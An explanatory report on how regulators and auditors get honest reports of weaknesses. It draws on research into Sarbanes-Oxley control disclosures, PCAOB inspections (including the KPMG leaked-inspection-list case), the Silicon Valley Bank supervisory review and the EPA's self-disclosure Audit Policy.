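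The right remedy depends on the examiner's motive. Moving examiners to a new bank every few years could weaken personal loyalties, but it would do much less if examiners fear what an honest rating might trigger, because the next examiner would have the same fear.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the changes that followed

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank, published a review the following month. It blamed the bank's board and managers first, but it also criticised its own supervisors for not fully appreciating the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and for not doing enough to get the bank to fix the weaknesses they did identify. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

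Michael Barr, the official who led the review, called it "a self-assessment", according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. It is more believable than most self-assessments because it criticises the organisation that wrote it. But it was not entirely against Barr's own interest, because he also blamed "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy", in a passage quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, and that shift began before he took the job in 2022. American Action Forum, a think tank, accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley*, but disputes the review's claim that looser rules for midsize banks were also to blame. It instead blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises.

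US regulators have since moved to narrow what examiners pursue. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule that would largely limit formal criticism to legal violations and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. In November the Federal Reserve published instructions for its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

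One argument for the narrower focus is that a bank with 31 open findings may not know which one could cause it to fail. Examiners who write fewer findings may also pursue each one harder. But a control can be broken for years before it costs the bank any money. If examiners must first show that a weakness could do serious financial harm, they may have to leave some broken controls alone until losses are close.

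## Company reports on accounting controls, with and without an outside audit

US accounting rules require listed companies to report serious flaws in their accounting controls, even flaws that have never caused an error. Only some of these companies must also have an outside auditor check the controls, so researchers can estimate how much the auditor adds.

### Three duties that began at different times

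After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave US listed companies three duties.

- Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief certify the company's controls every quarter. Benoit (2006), in *The Lord & Benoit Report*, explains that they are personally liable for what they sign, but need no supporting documents and no independent check.
- Under section 404(a), management assesses the controls at the end of each financial year and has to keep evidence for its conclusion.
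- Under section 404(b), an outside auditor tests the controls and gives an opinion on them (the attestation).

Management cannot call the controls effective in its yearly report if they have even one material weakness. A less serious flaw that still deserves the attention of the people overseeing the accounts is called a "significant deficiency" and does not prevent management from calling the controls effective.

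General Electric had a material weakness in its accounting controls in March 2005. Its executives told investors that the company had misapplied an accounting rule to some financial hedges made before August 2003 and had failed to correct the error. By September, they were certifying that the controls were effective.

| Duty | Larger companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executives certify controls each quarter (302) | From August 2002 | From August 2002 |
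| Management assesses controls each year (404(a)) | From November 2004 | From 2007 |
| Auditor attests (404(b)) | From November 2004 | Never required |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, kept postponing the audit for smaller companies until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, lists the current exemptions in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). They depend mainly on "public float", the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. A company is exempt if its float is below $75 million, or if its float is below $700 million and its yearly revenue is below $100 million. Newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion are also exempt for up to five years.

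### What changed at the first audit

Larger companies certified their own controls for about two years before an auditor had to test them. If those certificates had been accurate, many of the companies that failed the first audit should already have reported a problem. Benoit, working with the data firm Audit Analytics, checked the earlier certificates of all 586 larger companies whose first section 404 report found their controls ineffective.

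| Date of the section 302 certificate | Companies reporting ineffective controls (of 586) |
|---|---|
| A year before the first section 404 report | 47 (8%) |
| A quarter before | 75 (13%) |
| Same date as the section 404 report | 539 (92%) |

Another 20 companies described a material weakness in the quarter before and still called their controls effective. Even counting them, only 16 percent had given a warning. Benoit had an interest in the result, because his firm sells help with section 404 and he sent the report to a committee that was considering whether to exempt smaller companies from that section.

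A later academic study, Hermanson and Ye's *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers with SOX Section 404 Material Weaknesses* (2009), found a smaller gap. Of 451 larger companies with an adverse first audit report, 27 percent had disclosed at least one of the flaws earlier in the same financial year. This figure is probably higher because a company could count as having disclosed a flaw without calling its controls ineffective.

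All these percentages understate how many flaws the executives caught, because both samples contain only companies that still had a weakness at the end of the year. A company that found a flaw in spring, reported it and fixed it by December would have passed its audit and would not be in either sample. Some of the flaws were also new. In Governance Intelligence's *Control issues* (2006), the consultant Tricia Martin points out that changing financial systems can cause new problems. In the same article David Richards, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, calls it "very unlikely" that the problems had suddenly arisen in the last quarter. He must be right about most of the companies, since more than 450 of the 586 changed their answer in that quarter.

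But managers also had to document and test their controls for the first time in the same year, so an executive who had been signing certificates without much testing could have found flaws without an auditor's help.

Small companies began to assess their own controls in 2007 without an audit, which makes it easier to separate the effect of self-assessment from that of an audit. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, found that small companies disclosed material weaknesses substantially more often when they had their first control audit. But *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* reports that material misstatements became less likely once the unaudited assessments began, and that the drop was larger than at slightly bigger companies that were already having audits. This suggests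 that making managers test their controls is useful in itself. It doesn't prove that a self-assessment works as well as an audit, because the bigger companies may have made their easiest repairs years earlier.

### Who finds the flaws

When an outside auditor attests to a company's controls, the auditor and the managers almost always publish the same verdict. In the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt more companies from this audit, SEC staff found only two disagreements in all the reports they could compare for 2021 to 2024. Managers may be excellent judges of their own controls, but they also have little reason to publish a different verdict. Auditors tell management about any material weakness they find, and if management leaves it out, the auditor must disclose the omission publicly.

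Researchers need to see the auditor's files to find out who discovered a deficiency. Bedard and Graham obtained such files from several audit firms for *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (The Accounting Review, 2011). They found that auditors had detected about three-fourths of the deficiencies still unrepaired at year-end, usually by testing controls, and the companies' own staff had detected the rest.

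Auditors probably found less than three-fourths of all flaws, because staff can find and repair a flaw before the auditor's year-end verdict. Some companies may also have searched less carefully because they knew an auditor was coming. Still, the unrepaired flaws determine the yearly verdict, and most of them might have gone unreported without the auditors.

Bedard and Graham also found that companies often rated their flaws as less serious than the auditors did. A milder rating can allow a company to still report its controls as "effective". Honest confusion about the definitions should have produced errors in both directions, so the pattern suggests that managers preferred the milder rating. But auditors also have a motive to rate flaws as more serious, since they can get into trouble for missing a material weakness and seldom do for being too strict.

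### Clean reports from exempt companies

Small exempt companies often admit weaknesses. According to the SEC, 41.8 percent of management reports from companies with the smallest floats or revenues described ineffective controls from 2021 to 2024, compared with 15.7 percent for mid-sized companies and 5.2 percent for the largest. About a quarter of the smallest companies reported ineffective controls four years in a row. A company with three people in its accounts department may find it cheaper to keep admitting a weakness than to hire enough staff to split up the work.

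Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated how often small companies wrongly reported effective controls from 2007 to 2014. According to a summary on the legal blog freewritings.law, they concluded that about 9.3 percent of the exempt companies claiming effective controls actually had ineffective ones, and that attestation lowers this false-assurance rate to 5.8 percent. No auditor had given an opinion on the exempt companies' controls, so the 9.3 percent is an estimate based on inferring which companies were probably misreporting, rather than a count of proven cases.

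Together with the SEC's figures, this estimate implies that about 89 percent of exempt companies with a weakness report it. Out of 1,000 exempt companies, 418 would report a weakness and 582 would not. If 9.3 percent of those 582 were wrong, another 54 companies would have a weakness, for a total of 472. The calculation mixes two periods and assumes that no sound company reports a weakness by mistake. The result is still far above the 32.4 percent that Rice and Weber found, but they studied only companies that later restated their accounts. This leaves out the many small companies that report a weakness and never have to restate.

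Ge and colleagues then compared the money that exempt companies saved with what misreporting cost.

| | Estimate for 2007 to 2014 | Who gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million | Shareholders of all exempt companies |
| Lower operating performance because flaws went unrepaired | $719 million | Shareholders of the misreporting companies |
| Delayed falls in share prices | $935 million | Shareholders of the misreporting companies |

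The total fee saving is about $73,000 a year per company multiplied by 5,302. That total is right only if the 5,302 are yearly reports, with many companies counted several times, though the blog calls them firms. Ge and colleagues estimated the costs from later changes in the suspected misreporters' earnings and share prices. If at most 9.3 percent of the 5,302 reports were wrong, or about 490, the lost performance is at least $1.5 million per wrong report.

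Only one of the exemption's two costs is a real loss, so their total, which is several times the fees saved, overstates the harm. The $935 million comes from a delay in bad news. Investors who bought shares before the news came out paid too much, and those who sold to them gained the same amount. The $719 million is the real loss, but attestation would not have prevented all of it, because lowering the false-assurance rate from 9.3 to 5.8 percent removes only about three in eight of the wrong reports. If the $719 million covers every suspected misreporter, attestation might have avoided about $270 million of it, less than the $388 million in fees.

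These figures therefore don't show whether small companies should have the audit. They are stronger evidence that the exemption is unfair to some investors, because every exempt company saves a little money while shareholders in a few of those companies lose a lot.

### The companies exempted in 2020

In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in revenue from the requirement to have their internal controls audited. Many of them were biotechnology firms that had no product to sell yet. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019, revised 2024), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement*, compared companies just below the revenue limit with companies just above it, before and after the change. If the audit had been keeping accounts accurate, the newly exempt companies' accounts should have become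 less accurate relative to the others'. McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that material weaknesses, misstatements or unusual accounting adjustments increased.

The newly exempt companies also rarely chose to pay for the audit, and McCallen and colleagues conclude that the companies did not think it was worth the cost. The SEC says companies may ignore benefits to outsiders, such as greater confidence among investors in general.

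An earlier study by the same researchers, summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, used the $75 million limit in a similar way for 2004 to 2015. Companies required to have the audit paid about 50 percent more in audit fees than similar exempt companies, but the researchers found no evidence that the audited companies' accounts were more reliable. The weaknesses that exempt companies disclosed were also no worse at predicting later restatements.

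These results and those of Ge and colleagues can both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because the studies measured different things. Ge and colleagues estimated how often a company's report on its controls was wrong, whereas McCallen and colleagues mostly looked at whether its accounts were wrong. An exempt company with a broken control can still publish accurate accounts, because an outside auditor must still check the accounts. That auditor may correct an error without giving an opinion on the control that let it through.

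McCallen and colleagues counted disclosed weaknesses, but a count that stays steady after audits end is hard to interpret. Suppose 10 percent of companies have a material weakness and 60 percent of those report it, so 6 percent of all companies disclose one. If 15 percent have a weakness after the audits stop and only 40 percent of those report it, the share disclosing one would still be 6 percent, even though both the controls and the reporting had become worse.

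Timing could also hide an effect. The companies exempted in 2020 had recently had audits, and the SEC expects controls to weaken only gradually after an exemption. Errors then take time to come to light. A comparison of companies near a limit could also miss a difference as small as the one Ge and colleagues found, between 9.3 and 5.8 percent. That is three or four more wrong reports per hundred, and only some of those would ever lead to a misstatement.

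McCallen and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the 2020 exemption quickly made many companies' accounts less reliable. But the results don't show that investors can trust an unaudited report as much as an audited one.

### The GAO's figures on fees and restatements

The GAO tried to measure the cost of attestation in its 2025 report. Auditors do not charge for it separately, so the GAO followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. In the year of the change, the median increase in audit fees was $219,000, or 13 percent. Some of this increase may be due to company growth, which often ends the exemption and also raises audit fees. When the GAO adjusted for revenue, companies without an exemption still paid 19 percent more than exempt companies.

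The costs can be much higher at an individual company. A member of one company's audit committee told the GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. This person blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials replied that their standard had not changed since 2007.

The GAO also reviewed 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. It found that 73 percent of the exempt companies cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of the others. The samples were small, and the GAO warns against applying its results to all companies. The comparison also includes only companies that had already found an error, so it can't show whether they had warned investors in earlier reports.

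Restatement rates across all companies are more informative. According to the SEC, among companies that were not newly listed, 5.4 percent of the smallest later made a material correction to their accounts for a given year between 2021 and 2023. The rate was 4.8 percent for mid-sized companies, which generally had the audit, and 1.6 percent for the largest. The small gap between the first two groups may understate the audit's benefit, because many of the smallest companies have almost no revenue and therefore simpler accounts.

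### The proposal to exempt companies below $2 billion

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to require auditor attestation of controls only from companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two years running and have filed reports with the SEC for at least five years. At exempt companies, managers would still have to assess the controls, and an outside auditor would still check the accounts.

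The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would lose the attestation requirement, about 60 percent of those that now have it. If each saved the GAO's figure of $219,000, they would save about $350 million a year in total. The saving per company could be higher, because these companies are larger than the ones in the GAO's sample, or lower, because some of the cost of a first audit is one-time.

The SEC cites its staff's 2011 conclusion that auditors' tests had generally led larger companies to disclose flaws that management had not disclosed, and contrasts this with McCallen and colleagues' results. It argues that the newly exempt companies would be less likely than small companies to have weak controls, and that analysts, journalists and large investors watch them more closely. But it concedes that their controls may be stronger partly because auditors have been testing them.

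The studies of exemptions are a poor guide to this group because Ge and colleagues studied small companies and McCallen and colleagues studied companies with little revenue, while the proposal would exempt established businesses with floats of up to $2 billion. A study of acquisitions, described by CPA Practice Advisor (2019), may be more relevant to larger companies. A buyer can at first leave the acquired business out of its control audit, and buyers that did so were more likely to misstate their accounts in the year after the purchase. But buyers have more reason to leave out a business they know has messy accounts, so the missing audit may not have caused the errors.

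The five-year rule would exempt some companies far above the $2 billion limit. In a letter to the SEC, Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, gives the example of GE Vernova, an energy company with a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It already has an auditor's opinion on its controls, but it would be exempt because it separated from General Electric too recently to have five years of its own reports. Georgiev wants the SEC to keep the audit for the largest companies that already have it, and to shorten the waiting period for big businesses that split off from listed companies.

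Public comments were due by July 20, 2026, and at the end of October the plan was still a proposal. According to the law firm Cooley, the SEC assumes in its examples that the new rules take effect on August 1, 2027.

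## Why audited control reports still missed most known weaknesses

Many companies with a control weakness have reported that their controls were effective, even when an outside auditor also had to give an opinion. Rice and Weber measured a detection rate of 32.4 percent in a period when the law required auditors to test the controls of larger companies. So in most cases the auditor either didn't find the weakness or didn't report it.

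### Which companies gave no warning

Every restating company in Rice and Weber's sample had linked the original error to a flaw in its controls, so each had a weakness to report. The share that warned investors at the time fell over the study period.

Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise outside capital, were large, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor a lot for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they were in financial trouble, had previously disclosed control problems or restated their accounts, or had recently changed their auditor or managers. Rice and Weber also found more disclosure where auditors put in more effort.

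Several of these patterns suggest a motive. A company about to sell shares has more to lose from admitting a weakness, and an auditor who earns other fees from a client has more to lose by upsetting it. New managers can blame a weakness on their predecessors, so they have less reason to hide it. Size is harder to interpret, because a large company may have more to hide or may have more places where a flaw can go unnoticed.

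The result for big audit firms could be misleading, and Rice and Weber consider it especially uncertain. If a big firm finds a weakness, reports it, and corrects the errors it caused before the accounts come out, the company never has to restate them and so never enters the sample. The sample then contains mainly the weaknesses that big firms missed.

### Why other studies found lower rates

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found a much lower rate. Only 134 of 659 restating companies, or 20 percent, had reported a weakness beforehand.

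Most of the difference probably comes from which companies each study included. Of the 525 companies that gave no warning, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak, and the other 211 did not. The earlier study left out companies that never admitted weak controls. Without the 211, 134 of 448 companies gave a warning, or 30 percent, which is close to the earlier study's 32.4 percent. Some of the 211 may have made errors despite sound controls, in which case 20 percent is too low.

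DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, counted every company whose accounts later needed a material correction, regardless of what the company said about its controls. Their figures for clients of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) are lower still. An adverse opinion is an auditor's conclusion that the controls are not effective.

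| Year | Adverse opinions, all Big Four clients | Adverse opinions, clients with materially wrong accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10.0% | 19.9% |
| 2010 | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 2013 | 3.6% | 9.0% |

The fall between 2005 and 2010 helps to explain why companies were admitting fewer weaknesses. Better controls would explain why fewer companies overall received an adverse opinion, but not easily why auditors also flagged fewer of the companies whose accounts were wrong. In November 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard for control audits, which critics considered too expensive, with one that let auditors do less work in low-risk areas. Auditors may have cut too much work. Companies had probably also fixed their most obvious flaws by then, and the remaining ones may have been harder to find.

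In both 2005 and 2010, auditors were about twice as likely to give an adverse opinion to a company whose accounts were wrong as to clients overall. An adverse opinion was therefore about equally informative in both years, but far fewer companies received one in 2010.

### Companies that gave warning fared worse

If the law worked as intended, a company that hid a weakness and later had to restate its accounts would be worse off than one that had warned its investors. Rice and colleagues compared the two groups on four outcomes: SEC enforcement action, a class-action lawsuit by investors, replacement of the chief executive or finance chief within a year, and a change of auditor. They allowed for the size of the error, how long it lasted and how the share price reacted.

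Companies in both groups could suffer these penalties, but those that had given a warning were generally more likely to. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, an earlier warning raised the likelihood of a lawsuit by 5 to 10 percent, of a change in top management by 15 to 26 percent, and of a change of auditor by 6 to 9 percent. It also raised the likelihood of SEC action by about 6 percent, though the evidence for this was weaker. The pattern held even among companies that seemed to have misstated their accounts on purpose.

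Rice and colleagues suggest that managers who warn of a weakness will find it hard to claim later that they did not know about it. Managers who say nothing can still claim that. If the weakness never causes an error, nobody may ever find out about it, and if it does, penalties are no more likely than if the managers had warned of it.

Admitting a weakness may put a company under pressure to repair it and so help it avoid restating. This comparison misses that benefit because the sample excludes companies that avoided restating. But a manager can also repair a weakness quietly before the year-end report. Disclosure is therefore most damaging when a company cannot fix the problem in time, which is also when investors most need to know.

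The companies that gave warnings may also have had worse problems in ways the researchers could not measure, and these could have led to both the warnings and the penalties. Concealment also carries risk. Daniel Goelzer, a former acting chairman of the PCAOB, wrote on Global Compliance News that the SEC would quite likely act against people who knowingly hid a material weakness. But the SEC would have to prove that they knew, and a company that tests its controls lightly leaves little evidence of that. Rice and colleagues call for stricter enforcement but concede that it would be difficult because judging a control involves so much discretion.

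### What a reported weakness predicts

Many companies with weak controls report no weaknesses, but the weaknesses that companies do report are informative. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) tested whether reported weaknesses predict fraud by top managers. Many experts doubted this, because a chief executive can override even a good control.

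The researchers collected 14,093 opinions from auditors on companies' controls from late 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 reported a material weakness. They searched settled investor lawsuits and government enforcement actions for accounting frauds that became public in the three years after each opinion. They paired companies that had a reported weakness with similar companies that had none, matching them on size, losses, growth and other traits. Fraud came to light at 2.49 percent of the companies with a reported weakness and at 0.92 percent of the matched companies.

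The link between disclosed weaknesses and fraud might exist only because disclosure attracts investigators, who then find frauds that would have stayed hidden at other companies. To allow for this, Donelson and colleagues left out cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the disclosed weakness, and the link remained. Companies with reported weaknesses also scored higher on a measure based on signs of fraud in their accounts, which does not depend on anyone being caught.

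Only weaknesses that affect the whole company predicted fraud. Examples are poorly trained accounting staff, a weak internal audit team and managers with a poor attitude to controls. Flaws limited to one account or process, such as the way a company records its inventory, did not predict fraud. Of 27 frauds already under way when an auditor reported a weakness, only five were in the area where the auditor had found it. An investor who reads that a company has too few competent accountants should therefore worry about all of its figures.

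Even so, most frauds followed a clean opinion. In the whole sample, 225 opinions preceded a fraud. If the 2.49 percent rate holds for all 1,488 adverse opinions, about 37 of those 225 were adverse and the rest, about five in six, were clean. Some of the companies with clean opinions may have had good controls that their managers overrode.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The PCAOB checks auditors much as auditors check companies. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors read the files of selected audits to see whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In 2025 they reviewed 64 audits at each Big Four firm.

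Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, explain that the PCAOB chooses most of these audits because they look risky and picks some at random. To judge risk, it considers factors such as the client's industry and size and the audit firm's earlier results. Inspectors usually read only the riskier parts of a file. The deficiency rate, which is the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies, is therefore probably higher than the share among all audits. It can also change from year to year because the PCAOB has chosen different audits.

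A serious deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not that the opinion was wrong. The PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of 64 audits when it inspected Deloitte, all in how Deloitte had tested revenue or the controls over it. The companies' revenue figures may still have been correct.

The PCAOB publishes these findings, but it can't publish its criticisms of a firm's own quality controls unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix them, but it also means a company choosing an auditor may not learn about a problem until a year later, or ever.

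An audit firm can dispute the findings before they become public. According to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (Kramer, 2026), the firm receives a draft and has 30 days to challenge it with the PCAOB's board, which can change the draft. After the board issues the final version, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The whole process is confidential, so outsiders can't see which findings the board or the SEC removed.

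The PCAOB can also punish firms and individual auditors. A poor inspection result can hurt an auditor's pay and chances of promotion, but auditors told researchers that clients take little interest in the results. The pressure to improve therefore comes mainly from the regulator and inside the firm.

### Whether inspections improved control audits

In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. On average, the inspectors found deficiencies in the control work in 3.8 percent of the Big Four audits they inspected in 2010 and 32.7 percent of those they inspected in 2013. Since the inspectors were looking harder, this increase does not show that audits were getting worse.

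DeFond and Lennox tested whether the criticism changed what auditors did. Every US firm that audits listed companies is subject to inspection, so they had no uninspected group for comparison. Instead, they used 13,933 control opinions from 2010 to 2013 to compare each audit firm with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

Audit firms gave more adverse opinions after more critical inspections. The predicted chance that a client would receive an adverse opinion was 2.0 percent after a very mild inspection (at the 10th percentile of deficiency rates) and 5.2 percent after a very critical one (at the 90th).

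The additional adverse opinions seem to reflect better auditing, not just a wish to look strict. The inspectors checked the evidence behind an opinion and never criticised a firm in the sample for failing to give an adverse one, so a firm could not satisfy them just by changing its verdict. The auditors also became more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were wrong. Fees rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that those firms did more work.

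The inspectors' findings also give some idea of why auditors miss weaknesses. In 17 percent of the inspected audits, the auditor had not tested controls adequately. In only 2 percent, the auditor had found a flaw but had not properly assessed how serious it was. Too little testing therefore seems more common than poor judgement, although it is also easier for an inspector to prove.

Inspections seem to have improved control audits, but from a very low starting point. In 2013 the Big Four still gave clean opinions on controls to 91 percent of clients whose accounts were materially wrong. That figure somewhat overstates the failure, because DeFond and Lennox assume that every material error stems from a material weakness.

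### The leaked inspection lists at KPMG

An inspection works less well if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will read. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. People with access to the PCAOB's plans then leaked lists for later inspections. In 2016 senior KPMG staff used one of these lists to review selected audits again and improve the files before the inspectors arrived.

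The leak came to light in 2017 because someone inside KPMG reported it, and the firm then told the regulators. KPMG dismissed several partners, including the head of its US audit practice. In 2019 it admitted the facts and paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and its auditors' cheating on internal training exams.

KPMG's conduct was extreme, but auditors can also prepare for an inspection without a stolen list. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examines the checks that audit firms run on their own work. Audit teams could often predict which of their audits the firm would choose, and they put extra effort into those, which made a good rating more likely. Teams returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating, but worked harder on the same client in later years after a bad one. A predictable inspection can therefore improve the audit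 that inspectors look at while giving a false picture of the rest. Choosing more audits at random would make inspections harder to predict, but inspectors would then spend more time on audits that are probably sound.

### The 2025 inspection results and the PCAOB in 2026

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the six largest US audit firms.

| Share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
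|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates cover audits of the accounts as well as of controls. The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

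Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that audits improved so much in one year. He calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a Big Four rate of 14 to 17 percent, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. He also points out that the PCAOB dated two of the Big Four reports May 21, 2026, but dated Ernst & Young's July 22. He thinks the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings after the firms complained, but admits that this is speculation.

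Some evidence suggests that much of the improvement was real. In September 2025, months before the current chair took over, the PCAOB's acting chair said preliminary results were better than in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, though they have less political influence than the Big Four. Neither point rules out later changes to the findings. The PCAOB may also have chosen less risky audits to inspect, which would lower the rate even if auditors worked as before.

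Kramer's suspicion comes partly from political pressure on the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who took office in February 2026, previously worked at Ernst & Young. Kramer quotes a law firm advising auditors that there has "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

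Penalties have already become rarer. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 audit enforcement cases before its previous chair left in July, and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The earlier cases accounted for $17.3 million of the year's $17.6 million in fines. Cases take a long time to prepare, so part of the drop may reflect a rush to finish them before the leadership changed.

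*PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that Logothetis set out plans in June 2026 to revamp the inspection programme. In August the PCAOB said it would close the office that represents investors' interests. But in November it created five specialist enforcement units. *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) describes them as a way to strengthen its investigations. If auditors come to expect to negotiate findings away, a critical inspection will give them less reason to test controls harder.

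## Firms that reported their own environmental violations to the US regulator

US companies that warned investors about weak accounting controls often fared worse than companies that didn't. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to reward candour through its Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Most of the violations reported in the policy's early years involved missing paperwork, although in theory the policy should appeal mainly to companies that fear getting caught.

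### What the Audit Policy offers

A penalty for breaking a US environmental law generally has two parts. One takes back the money the company saved by breaking the law (the "economic benefit"), and the other punishes the company according to how serious the violation was (the "gravity" part). Suppose a factory saved $10,000 by not testing its waste water, and EPA would normally add $40,000 as punishment. Under the Audit Policy, EPA waives the whole $40,000 if the factory meets nine conditions, of which these matter most:

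- The factory found the violation through an audit or a compliance system, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days, before EPA or anyone else was likely to find out.
- It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days of discovery, and took steps to prevent a repeat.
- The violation caused no serious harm, and the factory had not committed the same or a closely related one in the past three years.

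The 21 days start as soon as any employee has good reason to believe that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't extend the deadline by putting off a formal decision. A factory that found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions gets 75 percent off the gravity part, and would pay $10,000 of the $40,000. EPA also does not recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet the relevant conditions.

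EPA can still collect the $10,000 the factory saved. Stafford (2007) explains in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* that a company could otherwise break the law deliberately, confess, and keep the savings.

Since December 2015, companies have made most of these disclosures online. Many concern a "right-to-know" law that requires companies to tell local authorities which hazardous chemicals they keep. For routine violations of that law, EPA's system automatically issues a notice that the company owes no civil penalty, and staff spot-check the cases. For most other violations, the company receives only an acknowledgement, and EPA decides whether to grant relief if it later considers enforcement.

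Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. EPA refused relief fewer than a dozen times on the grounds of serious harm or imminent danger. Either EPA interprets that exclusion narrowly, or companies that have caused serious harm rarely come forward. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports about 545 disclosures a year through the online system, more than half of them under the right-to-know law.

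### When confessing pays

A company that has found a violation can confess and pay a reduced penalty, r. If it keeps quiet, it risks the full fine, F, with a probability p that the regulator catches it, so silence costs pF on average. A company that cares only about the money will confess only if

r ≤ pF.

If F is $100,000 and p is 0.2, a company that stays silent expects to pay $20,000 on average, so reporting saves it money only if r is below $20,000. If p is 0.05, r must be below $5,000. A company that is sure nobody will catch it has no financial reason to report unless the regulator forgives the whole penalty, so self-reporting depends on a credible threat from outside.

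Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how a regulator can gain from self-reporting. If it sets the penalty for confessing (r) at about the chance of being caught times the full fine (pF), breaking the law costs a company as much as before, so deterrence is unchanged. But the regulator no longer needs to inspect the companies that confess. For example, a regulator that inspects a fifth of 1,000 factories makes 200 visits. If 300 factories confess, it can inspect a fifth of the other 700 with only 140 visits. If it cut visits further, p would fall and fewer companies would confess. In a related model of pollution control, the economist Arun Malik (1993) found an offsetting drawback. The regulator inspects less often but has to penalise companies more often, since every confession leads to a penalty.

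The Audit Policy doesn't set r at pF. It forgives the gravity part of the fine and usually leaves the economic benefit, so the incentive to confess depends on the mix. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, work this out. If the gravity part is a share x of the fine, a company that confesses pays (1 − x)F. Confession pays if (1 − x)F is less than pF, or

x > 1 − p.

The size of the fine does not affect whether a company gains from confessing. A company with a 20 percent chance of getting caught gains only if the gravity part is more than 80 percent of the fine. The 75 percent discount is much less attractive because the company still owes at least a quarter of the full fine. Whatever the violation, it gains from confessing only if its chance of getting caught is above 25 percent.

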